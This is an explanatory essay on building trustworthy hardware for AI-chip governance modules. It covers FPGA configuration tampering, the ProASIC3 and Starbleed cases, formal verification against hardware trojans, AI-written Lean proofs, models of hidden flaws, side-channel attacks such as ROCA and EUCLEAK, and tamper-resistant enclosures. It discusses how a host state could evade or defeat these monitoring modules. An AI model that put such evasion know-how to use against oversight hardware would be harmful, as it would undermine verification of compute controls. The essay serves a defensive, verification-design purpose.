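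*Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* describes both projects as works in progress, but Huang found that Prjxray could already show when a configuration switched on a feature nobody had seen before. The states could therefore reject any file that used an undocumented setting. They could also write separate decoders and require both to recover the agreed design from the file. But open tools only record what each setting normally does, so they can't reveal a trojan in the chip that hasn't been triggered.

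Once the states have approved a file, they can use its hash to confirm that every module has the same one. Huang considers this the main advantage of FPGAs, because experts can check a design once and others can verify that they have an identical copy. Inspectors should read the file directly from the separate memory chip with their own equipment. If they rely on the FPGA to report its configuration, a trojan could send back the approved file while the chip runs something else.

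### Keeping the approved circuit in the chip

An attacker has to alter or replace the silicon to change an ASIC after manufacture, but may only need to load a different configuration file to change an FPGA. The attacker doesn't even need to understand the whole file format, since researchers have inserted ready-made circuits into finished files. The host has physical possession of the module, so the lock on its configuration matters as much to the inspector as the circuit does.

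One of Trimberger's suggestions is to load the configuration file once at a secure site and never turn off the power. The file then never leaves the chip, but a power cut erases it. Another is to encrypt the file, so that the chip accepts only files encrypted with the right key. Problems with two commercial products show why rivals should be careful about relying on an FPGA's built-in protection.

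In 2012, Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and a colleague reported an undocumented way into the ProASIC3, an FPGA that Microsemi sold for military and other uses. According to the announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012), anyone with the key could disable or reprogram the chip, even after its user had locked it. The researchers had extracted this key and said four of the company's product families shared it.

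Microsemi replied that the chip had "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security", as Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012) reported. It said the researchers had found a factory testing facility, which it disabled in every chip it shipped and which only the customer's passcode could open. Customers could also choose a security setting that blocked passcodes. The researchers answered that customers had to activate a special protection that Microsemi hadn't told them about, and that an attacker could also extract the passcode.

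The evidence points more to an American design decision than to a trojan inserted at the factory. Many news reports blamed China, where the chip was said to have been made. Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, denies ever blaming China and says Microsemi later confirmed that the feature was its factory test interface. An outside researcher quoted by Schneier on Security also thought it was probably a debugging feature, perhaps part of a circuit block bought from another company.

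The intention behind the feature would make little difference to a host or inspector whose rival had the key. The feature was in the silicon, so auditing the configuration wouldn't have revealed it. Skorobogatov says only a new chip design could remove it. The case also weakens the argument that ordinary customers will expose tampering, since the feature was already in widely sold products before the researchers published it.

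The other problem, known as Starbleed, affects Xilinx's 7-Series. In 2020 Ender, Moradi and Paar showed that someone with an encrypted configuration and access to the chip's debugging connection could decrypt it without knowing the key. *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, from bunnie studios, describes how Huang's team reproduced the attack and got around a countermeasure that the three researchers had proposed.

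If the states publish their configuration, an attacker gains little by reading it, unless it contains a signing key. The states should worry more about whether the host can load a different configuration. Huang found that 7-Series chips that keep their encryption key in battery-backed memory must also accept unencrypted files, so encryption wouldn't stop a host from substituting its own circuit. He recommends sealing the debugging connection and the memory chip in epoxy, so that any attempt to reach them leaves a mark. In a flexHEG module, the Secure Enclosure would have to provide this protection, even if the module held no secrets.

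### Precursor and the move to a custom chip

Huang's team used both approaches in Precursor, a pocket-sized device for private communication. They built it around a 7-Series FPGA so that users wouldn't have to trust a factory-made processor. Users can compile the processor's design themselves, with their own random seed, and load it into the chip. They can also check the keyboard by holding it up to a light and see the screen's transistors through a cheap microscope.

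Huang called the FPGA a compromise because its silicon was closed and its design software was proprietary. He chose a 7-Series FPGA over a competing chip partly because it used a quarter to half the power. Researchers had also studied the 7-Series for years. They had mapped its key storage down to the transistors and reported no hidden access for law enforcement and no flaw that would allow a fully remote attack. The Apple IIe's processor has similarly benefited from long study.

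Huang's next project was a custom chip, the Baochip-1x. In an earlier talk, transcribed by diyhpl.us as *Bunnie Studios*, he had said he would eventually move away from the FPGA to cut costs, reach more people and improve performance. The FPGA processor runs at 100 MHz, according to *The Precursor*, while the new chip's main processor runs at 350 MHz. In Crowd Supply's *Xous 0.10.0 Introducing Baochip-1x Support*, Huang compares Precursor's price of about $600 with about $9 for a board with the new chip. This exaggerates the saving, because Precursor is a complete device with a screen and keyboard.

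Huang acknowledges that the change removes the protection users had from compiling their own processor. To partly make up for this, the chip comes in a package with a polished, exposed back for infrared inspection. Another post on bunnie studios explains that this inspection can set an upper limit on how much memory the chip contains. Extra memory would be useful to an attacker and almost impossible to find with software or power measurements. Even so, users have to trust the factory more than they did with Precursor.

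They also have to accept some closed circuitry. bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x* says the design files are public for every part that computes on data, but not for the internal data bus, the USB connection or some analog parts. Huang thinks a competitive, fully open chip could be more than a decade away and preferred to release a mostly open one now. He could afford it because the company Crossbar let him add his processor to unused space on a chip it was already developing. That chip also contains Crossbar's proprietary ARM processor, and a switch determines which processor is active. Two rival states would probably refuse a module with a second, closed processor, so they would have to pay for their own chip.

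Huang's reasons for the change apply only partly to governance modules. Cankaya's cost estimate for a large data center comes to about $46,500 per AI chip, so adding a $600 module to each chip would raise the total by 1.3 percent. Petrie and Aarne guess that an increase of 1 to 2 percent would be acceptable in typical cases, 5 percent if regulations required it, and 20 percent with strong support from leaders. A $4,000 FPGA beside every chip would add 8.6 percent, so it would need strong support from leaders, but a few FPGAs in network taps would cost almost nothing by comparison.

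FPGAs are slower and use more power than ASICs, which matters more if the module has to recheck an AI chip's calculations. They are already fast enough for hashing. A hash circuit doesn't need a processor, so it avoids much of the complexity in Precursor.

### FPGAs, older ASICs and separate parts compared

The clearest advantage of FPGAs is that they save time, since the states can buy the chips now and focus on the configuration. An ASIC on an older process node takes longer, but it gives inspectors far fewer transistors to examine and has no configuration for the host to replace. Discrete parts, such as the separate transistors and resistors in Kowitt's neutron detector, are the easiest to inspect but suit only the simplest tasks. A single hash core built from them would cover 20 square metres if each transistor took up a square centimetre.

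| | FPGA | Trailing-node ASIC | Discrete parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be trusted | The fixed loading, clock and input/output circuits, the tools that check the configuration, and the lock that keeps it in place | That the factory built the agreed layout in every copy | That each part is what it appears to be, and that nobody swaps it later |
| How inspectors check it | Audit the file, randomise the layout, and image a sample of blank chips | Image a random sample and compare it with the agreed layout | X-ray parts, test them on a bench or cut them open |
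| Speed | Enough to hash 400 Gb/s with twelve cores | About 9 Gb/s per simple hash circuit at 200 MHz, with more circuits for faster links | Enough for counting detector pulses, but not for network traffic |
| Cost | About $4,000 for a mid-range chip, less for a small one | Low per chip, but with a large initial cost for design and masks | Cheap parts, but a lot of work to assemble and inspect them |
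| Time to deploy | Chips are available now, and the states have to agree on and test a configuration | Probably years, with 10 to 40 person-years of design work for a flexHEG processor | Short for a simple sensor, once the states agree on how to check the parts |

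## Can a small design be proved to do only what it should?

Even a chip that matches its agreed layout exactly may contain a trojan that its designer put there. Formal verification can rule out many trojans of this kind. It uses mathematical proof to establish how a circuit behaves in every possible case, whereas testing covers only the cases that somebody tried. It works well on small digital circuits, and AI is now extending it to larger ones. But a proof covers only the behaviour it mentions, and it stops at the design. Two states therefore have to answer three separate questions:

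- Does the specification say what both of them want?
- Does the logic meet the specification?
- Do the manufactured gates match the logic?

### A counter that must never go down

Suppose a module contains an 8-bit counter that adds one whenever it receives a tick. Let c be the count now and c′ the count one step later. The inspector asks for this property:

c′ ≥ c, for every value of c, with or without a tick.

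The counter has 256 possible values, and each step either has a tick or doesn't, so a program can check all 512 cases. An ordinary counter fails in one case, when a tick at 255 returns it to 0. If the designer makes the counter stop at 255 instead, all 512 cases pass. The property then holds for every step from every value, so it also holds for runs of any length.

Requiring only that the counter never go down is still a poor specification, because a counter stuck at zero meets it. The inspector wants c′ = c + 1 after a tick, until the counter is full, and c′ = c otherwise. This still doesn't specify what happens in a power cut or who may reset the counter. No software can settle those points, so the states have to negotiate them.

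Checking every case soon becomes impossible, because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states.

| Bits of memory | Possible states | Time to try each one, at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | Under a microsecond |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 4 seconds |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| 1,600 (the internal state of SHA-3) | More than 10^481 | Impossible |

Engineers have three main ways to deal with this. In simulation, they run the design on chosen inputs, which can reveal faults but can't show that none remain. In model checking, software turns the question into a logical formula, such as "is there any count and any input for which c′ < c?", and a program called a solver searches for such a case without trying the states one by one. If one exists, the solver reports it as a counterexample. In theorem proving, a person or an AI writes a chain of logical steps, and a computer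 checks each one. *Rtl2lean* (2026) notes that a model checker explores a finite set of states, while a theorem can cover arbitrary inputs and runs of any length. A theorem can also cover a counter of any width, since the proof needs only the fact that c + 1 is greater than c.

Model checking a processor takes a lot of manual work because the solver may start from a state the circuit can never reach and report a false problem. Engineers then have to find and prove an invariant, a fact that is true in every reachable state.

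### Hidden triggers

A malicious designer could add a trojan that resets the counter to zero when a 64-bit input, such as a licence number, equals one secret value. Someone who tests a billion random values a second for a year has a 0.17 percent chance of finding it. If the trojan waits for two secret values in a row, a billion such testers working since the Big Bang would have an even smaller chance.

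A model checker determines whether any input can make the count fall, so finding the trojan doesn't depend on luck. Because the trojan compares the input with the secret value bit by bit, the checker's solver can work out the required bits and report the trigger.

Some model checkers examine only a fixed number of clock cycles after the circuit starts. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) points out that a trojan designed to activate after that limit would evade them. Proving the property for one step from any state, as with the 8-bit counter, covers those later cycles too.

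In a module that already has a hash circuit, an attacker could also make the trigger depend on the hash of an input. To expose the trigger, the solver would have to find an input with a particular hash, which hash functions are designed to make impractical. But it also couldn't prove a false property, so the states should treat an unfinished proof as a failure, even if the designer blames the solver.

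### Behaviour that nobody asked for

A proof that the count is always right does not rule out a spare pin that transmits the host's data. For a very small circuit, the states can avoid this problem by specifying every output in every clock cycle. For larger circuits, they can add an information-flow property, which restricts which signals may influence others.

The checker compares two copies of the module. Both receive the same ticks, but the host's secret data differ between them. If their outputs ever differ, the secret data must have influenced them, so nobody has to guess how a leak might work. A hash circuit needs an exception because its output is supposed to depend on the data. The property being checked can allow the agreed hash to leave at an agreed time and forbid every other difference.

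Two teams checked Microsoft's small CHERIoT-Ibex processor, and their results show why both kinds of proof matter. The processor checks each memory access against a set of permissions, which a program may narrow but never widen. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) proved that the processor's exchanges with memory match the official specification, however long it runs. They found around 30 bugs in the process, four of which let a program widen its own permissions.

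In *VeriCHERI*, Duque Antón, Jauch and colleagues (2024) checked only whether a program could read or change protected memory, without using the specification. They needed four properties and about two person-months, and found three bugs. In one, the processor fetched an instruction from forbidden memory and then discarded it, but the time this took depended on two bits of the instruction, so an attacker could learn those bits by timing the processor. Every result the processor produced was correct, so, as Ploix and colleagues acknowledge, a proof like theirs can't find this leak.

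Comparing two copies can also expose trojans directly. In *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*, Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023) gave both copies the same inputs but allowed them different histories. A trojan might then be active in one copy and dormant in the other, and any difference between them would reveal it. The length of the trigger doesn't matter, because the solver can start just after the trigger has occurred. Together with a check for circuitry that the inputs never reach, the method found all 28 trojans in a public collection of encryption circuits. Each property took one to three seconds to check.

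The researchers left out three designs with trojans that respond immediately to the current input, because both copies would misbehave in the same way. The method works only for circuits whose result should depend solely on the current input. It would raise false alarms for a counter, whose result also depends on its previous state. It could work for SHA-3 if the checker treated the state left by the previous block as an input.

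### OpenTitan, Ibex and seL4

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a flexHEG module could build on open-source projects, including OpenTitan and seL4. OpenTitan is a security chip, used in Chromebooks, that checks whether a computer is starting approved software. It has its own processor and several encryption circuits, so it is far larger than a counter or a hash core.

Publishing a design doesn't replace proving that it does only what it should, since years of open development have not removed all of OpenTitan's flaws. *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects* (2024) found that 52.9 percent of the OpenTitan bugs in the period it studied affected security, and that the encryption blocks had the most. Most repairs changed a single file and no more than 30 lines. In *Mjolnir* (2026), MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues had AI agents read 23,500 lines of OpenTitan's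 top-level hardware code. The scan cost $146 and found five more security flaws, all of which the maintainers confirmed. Some of the flaws that such scans find are missing protections against physical attack, so not all of them give an attacker a way in.

Formal tools can miss flaws in large designs too. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) tested leading tools on known hardware bugs and found that they missed some classes of bug entirely. One reason was that engineers often leave the internals of some parts of a large chip out of the analysis to keep the calculation manageable. A module of a few thousand gates would not need this shortcut.

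OpenTitan uses the Ibex processor, which Microsoft extended to make CHERIoT-Ibex. Ploix and colleagues also checked the original Ibex, which engineers had already tested extensively, and found a flaw in its memory protection. When a program changed the protection rules in a certain way, the processor still checked the next instruction against the old rules.

The CHERIoT-Ibex proof doesn't cover multiplication and division, and it assumes that nobody ever switches the processor into debug mode. A host or inspector would worry about that assumption, since the disputed way into the ProASIC3 FPGA was through its test circuitry. A governance module should either have no debug mode or come with a proof that nobody can switch that mode on after installation.

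The best-known software proof is for seL4, an operating system kernel, the program that controls what other programs can do. In 2009 its developers finished proving that about 8,700 lines of C code met their specification, after roughly 20 person-years of work. The proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, so it would not reveal a trojan in the processor. Another advantage of fixed-function logic is that it needs only a hardware proof, whereas a module that runs software needs a software proof as well.

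### Agreeing on the specification

A specification for a counter fits on one line, but one for a processor is long enough for readers to misunderstand. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) describes a mathematical version of the instruction set that Ibex uses, supported by 131 machine-checked proofs. The researchers still needed the official test programs to catch places where people had misread the original document. Two states should likewise run ordinary tests on their specification before trying to prove that a circuit meets it.

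Security requirements are harder to specify than correct results. *Security Properties for Open-Source Hardware Designs* (2024) finds many open designs and checking tools, but few security properties for the tools to check. Even people on the same side may disagree about what counts as a flaw. When more than one maintainer of Caliptra, another open security chip, judged the same 56 findings from the AI scans, MacDonald and colleagues measured only 51 percent agreement. One maintainer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit a flaw by itself, and less to missing safeguards.

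Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals work through the design together and require a reason for each choice, so that any choice without a good one would stand out. This is practical for a counter or a standard hash function, but it could take years for a general-purpose processor.

### From the logic to the gates

A corrupt synthesis program could add a trojan while turning the verified code into gates. To catch this, an equivalence check pairs each memory element in the code with its counterpart in the list of gates. For each pair, a solver checks whether any combination of inputs and stored values would make the two differ after one clock cycle. For example, the code might set an output to 1 when two inputs differ, and the synthesis program might build this from four NAND gates. Checking all four input combinations shows that the two versions match. Because the solver compares one cycle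 at a time, equivalence checking can handle much larger designs than model checking.

As with FPGA tools, each state should use its own checker, which would be feasible to write for a module of a few thousand gates. The states would have to repeat the check whenever software changes the gates, for example to add test circuitry, and then confirm that the layout contains the same gates and connections. They would need microscopes to check that the factory built that layout.

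Proof is also much less useful for the sealed enclosure around the chip. Aarne and Petrie expect the states to need a new, jointly designed enclosure even if they can verify an existing processor design.

### Proofs written by AI

Writing proofs by hand has been the main obstacle to theorem proving for hardware, and AI is quickly removing it. In *CircuitProver*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 63 small circuits, averaging 43 lines of hardware code. The agent wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. With Claude Opus 4.8, it proved all 63 in about eight minutes each, and the proofs hold for any circuit width. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it proved 31.

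The team also tried multipliers and dividers from two open-source processors. The largest, a 377-line multiplier, took 23 minutes. This kind of arithmetic is hard for model checkers, and the CHERIoT-Ibex proof left it out.

The largest AI-written hardware proof so far covers a much more complex design. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (Lee and Kang, 2026) verifies a processor that can start instructions before earlier ones have finished. The theorem covers any number of these processors sharing a memory, but it assumes that the memory works and leaves out caches. AI agents wrote most of the proof. The two researchers wrote the initial specifications and had to approve any changes to them.

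The researchers and the agents both made mistakes in the specifications. One agent found that the researchers had left out a detail about how the processor loads data, and the omission allowed behaviour they meant to forbid. In another case, an agent described certain memory operations wrongly, and the researchers had to suggest the right approach. A proof checker can't reliably catch such errors, because it only confirms that a proof supports the statement it is given.

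AI can also help with other methods. *CIll* (2026) uses a language model to suggest the invariants that a model checker needs, and tests this on three small processors. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) applies AI agents to xv6, a small teaching operating system, making it a modern counterpart to the work on seL4.

Current methods can readily prove that counters, licence checks, hash cores and modest processors do only what they should. No published proof covers a design close to the size of flexHEG's recomputation processor. But much of that chip would consist of copies of the same arithmetic unit, and one proof can cover all the copies. The software and the connections between the units would probably be harder to verify.

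As proofs become easier to produce, people will spend more time reading specifications. In CircuitProver, the agent translates a circuit's English description into the formal statement that it then proves, so two states would have to read that statement themselves. For one change to their specification, Lee and Kang compared about 500 lines of AI-written definitions with the originals by hand.

### Would both states accept the same proof checker?

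Neither state has to trust the AI that wrote a proof. Lean passes every proof to its kernel, a relatively small program that checks each logical step. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) explains that a mistaken or dishonest AI therefore can't get a false proof accepted if the kernel is sound. Yang and colleagues also reject any proof that contains commands such as "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof.

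One state might still suspect that the other knows of a flaw in the kernel. This is easier to deal with than a suspicious chip, because a proof is a file that each state can check on its own computers, using a checker that its own engineers wrote. Programmers have already written independent checkers for Lean in other programming languages. A false proof would have to pass both states' checkers, and if the checkers disagreed, the states could find and examine the disputed step.

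Commercial model checkers are less suitable for rivals. Both teams that checked CHERIoT-Ibex used commercial tools, one made by the American company Cadence and the other by Siemens. Yang and colleagues note that these tools mainly report whether a property passed or failed and hide the reasoning. A state that couldn't buy the tool, or didn't trust it, would have no proof to check. Ploix and colleagues made their proofs run quickly partly because they hoped others could repeat them with non-commercial tools. Some solvers can output a proof as a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

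Both states' checkers could still accept a correct proof about the wrong circuit. CircuitProver translates hardware code into Lean with a program, and an error in that translation would mean the proof describes a circuit that differs from the real design. Its developers compared the original and translated circuits on every input at small sizes. The two states could go further by each writing a translator and proving that the results are equivalent.

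Rival states would also need to know which parts the proof leaves out. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a flaw in a system that checks whether software ran correctly. Lean proofs had established strong security properties for only some parts of that system. In a governance module, a random number generator or a power sensor relies on analog effects that a proof about digital logic doesn't describe, so the states would have to test those parts physically.

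## Does a simple, open design help defenders or attackers more?

Even a module that both states have proved correct can have flaws, because a proof covers only the behaviour in its specification. A simple design has fewer flaws, which favours defenders. An open design helps both attackers and defenders, so it can make a module less secure if attackers study it harder than defenders do. A rival state that finds a flaw may also keep it secret for its own use.

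### What each side gains

A small circuit has fewer places for mistakes, and reviewers can examine all of it before the factory makes any chips. If its security doesn't depend on keeping the plans secret, stealing them doesn't help an attacker. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* traces this idea to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who advised in the nineteenth century assuming that the enemy knows how a cipher works and keeping only the key secret. Openness may also improve the design from the start, because people work more carefully when they expect others to read the result.

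An open design gives attackers a full blueprint, which shows them where to look for weaknesses. They can also build exact replicas and practise in their own laboratory, where the other side can't see the failures, until an attack works reliably. If every AI chip has the same module, an attack that works on a replica should work on all of them. Ansari similarly says that flexHEG's single processor is easier to protect than security circuits spread across a chip but creates a single point of failure. Nobody can patch fixed logic, so a flaw remains until the states replace the chips.

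Under joint inspection, each state both defends and attacks the hardware, whereas in most security work different people do these jobs. Suppose American reviewers discover a way to make a counter run slow. If they report it, neither state can use it. If they keep quiet, the United States could train a forbidden model at home, but China may have found the same flaw and could do the same. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a state helping to design a module could deliberately steer it towards a subtle weakness, especially in complex parts that are hard to verify formally, such as the enclosure.

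### A model of hidden flaws

A simple model helps separate the effects of simplicity and openness. Suppose a design has N flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability a, a defender finds it with probability d, and neither's success affects the other's. The defender fixes everything it finds before manufacture. The expected number of flaws known only to the attacker is then

N × a × (1 − d)

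and the chance that there is at least one is 1 − [1 − a(1 − d)]^N. Nobody has measured these quantities for a governance module, so the figures below are only illustrative.

| Design | N | a | d | Flaws only the attacker knows | Chance of at least one | Flaws the defender missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, moderate search | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | Almost 100% | 50 |
| Complex, thorough search | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | Almost 100% | 10 |
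| Simple, moderate search | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 68% | 2 |
| Simple, thorough search | 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 31% | 0.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from having fewer flaws. Cutting N from 100 to 4 reduces the attacker's private stock of flaws by a factor of 25, while a more thorough search by both sides reduces it by less than a factor of three. Even in the best case, the attacker has a 31 percent chance of knowing about an unfixed flaw.

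Opening a design can help attackers more than defenders. Suppose a closed design has ten flaws, and attacker and defender each find 30 percent of them. On average, the attacker knows of 2.1 flaws that the defender has missed. Suppose the states then open the design, and the attacker's large government team finds 90 percent of the flaws while the defenders' reviewers find only 50 percent. The attacker now knows of 4.5 flaws that the defenders have missed. To get that number back to 2.1, the defenders would have to find about 77 percent of the flaws. One reason for such a gap, which Anderson discusses, is that volunteers find some components boring and are unlikely to give them as much attention as an enemy government might.

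The result changes over a longer period, because attackers can keep searching after installation, when defenders can no longer change the chip. Attackers can find at most the N(1 − d) flaws that defenders missed. In the ten-flaw example, that is seven flaws for the closed design and five for the open one. Openness therefore gives attackers more flaws at first but fewer in the end. For a module that must work for many years, the number of flaws left at manufacture may matter more than how quickly attackers find them.

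Both rivals need to inspect the design, so they can only choose whether to show it to everyone else. The most dangerous attackers already have the blueprint, so publishing it does little to raise a. If outside reviewers raised d from 0.5 to 0.8, the attacker's private stock of flaws would fall from 4.5 to 1.8, below the 2.1 of the closed design. Publication would help thieves and other governments, but they would need physical access to a guarded module to use many of the flaws.

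### Overlapping and unreported finds

The model treats the two searches as independent, but some flaws are easier for everyone to find. Suppose that half of the complex design's 100 flaws are easy, with a 90 percent chance of discovery by each side, and half are hard, with a 10 percent chance. Each side still finds 50 on average, but only 9 of the attacker's are flaws the defender missed, instead of 25. Shared tools and training therefore help the defender. A method that only one state has can do the opposite, because that state may find exactly the flaws its rival missed.

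Flaws can also be related. Anderson describes the processors that banks use to protect cash card PINs. For most of two decades, few people outside the industry paid attention to their obscure design. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. If a governance module used twelve copies of one hash circuit, any mistake in the circuit would appear in all twelve, so one discovery could defeat the whole device.

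The model's promising result weakens most when states don't report the flaws they find. The figure of 0.36 for the simple design assumes that one state attacks while the other reports everything it finds. If both keep quiet, nobody fixes anything, and each state expects to know of 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 usable flaws, ten times as many. Thorough inspection then makes the problem worse, because it gives each state more flaws to use.

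However, simplicity gives the states some reason to report flaws. If one state finds a flaw in the simple design, there is a 90 percent chance that the other knows about it too, so a state that keeps quiet is probably leaving its rival able to cheat as well. In a complex design, the rival might have only a 10 percent chance of finding the same flaw, so keeping quiet is safer. This incentive to report is weaker for a state that already plans to cheat and doesn't much care whether its rival does. It doesn't apply to a planted flaw, which the designer would choose because the other state is unlikely to recognise it.

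### Theories of open and closed security

In 2002 Anderson proved that, under ideal conditions, open and closed systems are equally secure. His theorem uses a standard model of how large systems improve with testing. After t hours of testing and repair, the chance of finding a flaw in the next hour is roughly K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original work.

Suppose hiding the design makes every flaw take five times as long to find, for attackers and defenders alike. The defenders' 10,000 hours of testing then remove only as many flaws as 2,000 hours would have removed from an open design. This leaves easier flaws for attackers to find, but each one takes them five times as long as it would in an open design, so the two effects cancel out.

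The theorem assumes that there are enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one immediately. A small module in fixed silicon doesn't meet most of these conditions, because it has only a few flaws, two governments search for them deliberately, and repair after installation is slow. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether to open the design, but it rules out the claim that openness always favours defenders.

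In another of Anderson's calculations, more directly relevant to simplicity, a system has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one of them, and will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours has only about a 0.1 percent chance of having found that same flaw. If the system had only four equally obscure flaws, the attacker would need about 250 million hours to find one. The attacker's advantage comes from the large number of rare flaws, so a design small enough to have only a few can remove it.

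In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla asked whether finding and publishing flaws made software safer. If researchers were using up a limited stock of flaws, the rate of discovery should have fallen as each product aged. Records of flaws published between 1997 and 2002 gave only weak support for this. At best, the stock halved in about two and a half years, and Rescorla couldn't rule out that it wasn't shrinking at all. Publishing flaws also revealed them to every attacker, while many users were slow to patch.

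Rescorla's test for whether to disclose a flaw depends on the probability p that an attacker would otherwise rediscover it. Disclosure reduces the expected harm if

p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

where C_private is the cost of attacks while only a few people know about the flaw, and C_public is the cost of attacks after publication. If p is 0.1, disclosure pays only if secret attacks would cost more than nine times as much as public ones. If p is 0.9, it pays even if they would cost only a little over a ninth as much.

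Ordinary software of that period had many flaws and probably a low p, whereas a simple module studied intensely by two governments would have a high p. Before manufacture, there are also no modules to attack, so C_public is zero and the states should report every flaw immediately. After installation, Rescorla's warning applies again, and the states might do better to replace the modules before they publish the flaw.

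### Flaws that certification missed

Two flaws in security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon show how long mistakes can last in closed designs. The earlier one, ROCA, affected RSA, a method of encryption and signing whose private keys are made from pairs of large prime numbers. The chips chose primes with a hidden pattern, so an outsider could work out a private key from the matching public key. According to *Vulnerable RSA generation CVE-2017-15361*, an announcement from the Czech university laboratory CRoCS, the flaw had been in certified chips since at least 2012. Working out a private key of a common length would cost about $40,000 at most.

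The researchers found the pattern by studying a large number of keys that the chips had produced, without opening a chip or reconstructing its software. They confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys, and *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec 2017) estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that Estonia blocked the affected national identity cards that November, although officials had seen no evidence of identity theft.

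The other flaw, EUCLEAK, is a better test of the argument for simplicity. It affected the chips inside YubiKeys, small devices used to log in to websites. Roche (2024) explains in *EUCLEAK* that makers of such chips deliberately keep the hardware, software and communication simple so that evaluators can check them. Even so, the flaw went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels.

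The time needed for one step in creating a signature varied slightly with a secret number. With laboratory equipment and a few minutes' access to the chip, an attacker could record its electromagnetic signals and later calculate the signing key. A proof that every signature was correct would not have revealed this leak, as with the timing leak in CHERIoT-Ibex.

Roche's work also shows how useful a replica can be. He worked out how the chip made signatures by experimenting on a programmable smartcard with a similar chip. Once the attack worked on that card, he needed only 15 days to adapt it to a YubiKey. He concluded that every Infineon security chip using the same software library was vulnerable, and his list includes models made at 90 nm and at 28 nm. Within months of the attack's publication, the security company NCC Group took on a request to duplicate it, as Kondziela (2025) describes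 in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*.

In both cases, outsiders eventually found flaws that official evaluators had missed. This counts against relying on secrecy and a few official evaluators, but it doesn't prove that an open design would have done better. Secrecy did slow Roche down. His project lasted two years, with long pauses, and most of it went into reconstructing the chip's method. An open design would have saved attackers that work, but it would also have let any reviewer notice that the timing depended on a secret. Both flaws also involved secret keys, which a tap that only hashes traffic doesn't need.

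The record of open designs is mixed too. Rescorla mentions flaws in OpenSSH, an open program for secure remote access, that were in the original code and survived extensive audits. Anderson notes that Linux, which is open, and Windows, which is closed, each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users to expose its faults. He suggests that better code or more effective testing made up the difference for Linux. These are large software systems from more than twenty years ago, so they are weak evidence about a circuit of a few thousand gates. OpenTitan, in which AI scans recently found flaws, is a closer comparison.

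### Why enclosure makers still keep secrets

Makers of tamper-resistant enclosures still rely heavily on secrecy. The US standard FIPS 140 rates the physical protection of devices that handle cryptographic keys. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines, but little public information about how any of them resist tampering. They suspect the makers are hiding the details on purpose, because physical security favours attackers more than cryptography does. Researchers did extract a key from an older IBM model. Nobody has publicly broken the current devices, but it is unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state.

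Kerckhoffs's advice is harder to follow for an enclosure than for a cipher. A cipher's design can be public because guessing the key would take too long, but an enclosure's security may depend on where its sensors are and how sensitive they are. An attacker who knows these details can plan a way around the sensors. Two rivals can't solve this by hiding the details, because each has to check that the other hasn't left a way in.

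One partial solution is to give each enclosure a secret that nobody chose, using a physically unclonable function (PUF), which turns small manufacturing differences into a number. Petrie and Aarne suggest embedding a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall and deriving the module's key from the mesh's electrical properties. Cutting the mesh would change those properties, so the module could no longer derive its key and sign reports. Both states could know the complete design without knowing the keys, because each mesh would produce a different one. However, measuring the mesh might take seconds, so stopping some attacks would also require faster sensors.

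A module that only records needs this protection less, because evidence of tampering is enough. Petrie and Aarne note that people have apparently defeated some Cold War seals, but think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data center's chips without anyone noticing.

### Attackers who must not be caught

An attacker usually needs to find only one weakness, while the defender has to close them all. An arms control agreement partly reverses this, because a state that wants the benefits of both cheating and the agreement will cheat only if it expects to escape detection. Security researchers call such an attacker a covert adversary. It has to avoid every inspection, camera and informer each time it cheats, while the other state needs to catch it only once.

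Cheating is attractive to such a state only if

G > q × L

where G is the gain from cheating, q is the chance of detection, and L is the loss if caught. If the loss is 20 times the gain, any chance of detection above 5 percent is enough to deter it. The chance also grows with the scale of the attack. If physically altering one module carries a 0.5 percent risk of detection, altering 1,000 carries a 99.3 percent risk, assuming the risks are independent. Stealing data may require only one altered module, so this protects the inspector much better than the host.

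A flaw in the logic is more dangerous than a physical attack because exploiting it may leave no marks. The host could exploit it on every module at little extra risk, as long as the false reports still agreed with power readings and other evidence. Practising on replicas helps the host attack the module, but the host can't learn from them which modules the inspectors will choose next or what a foreign intelligence service already knows. The states can therefore publish the design and keep the random choices secret until the last moment, just as a cipher's design can be public if its key stays secret (Kerckhoffs's principle).

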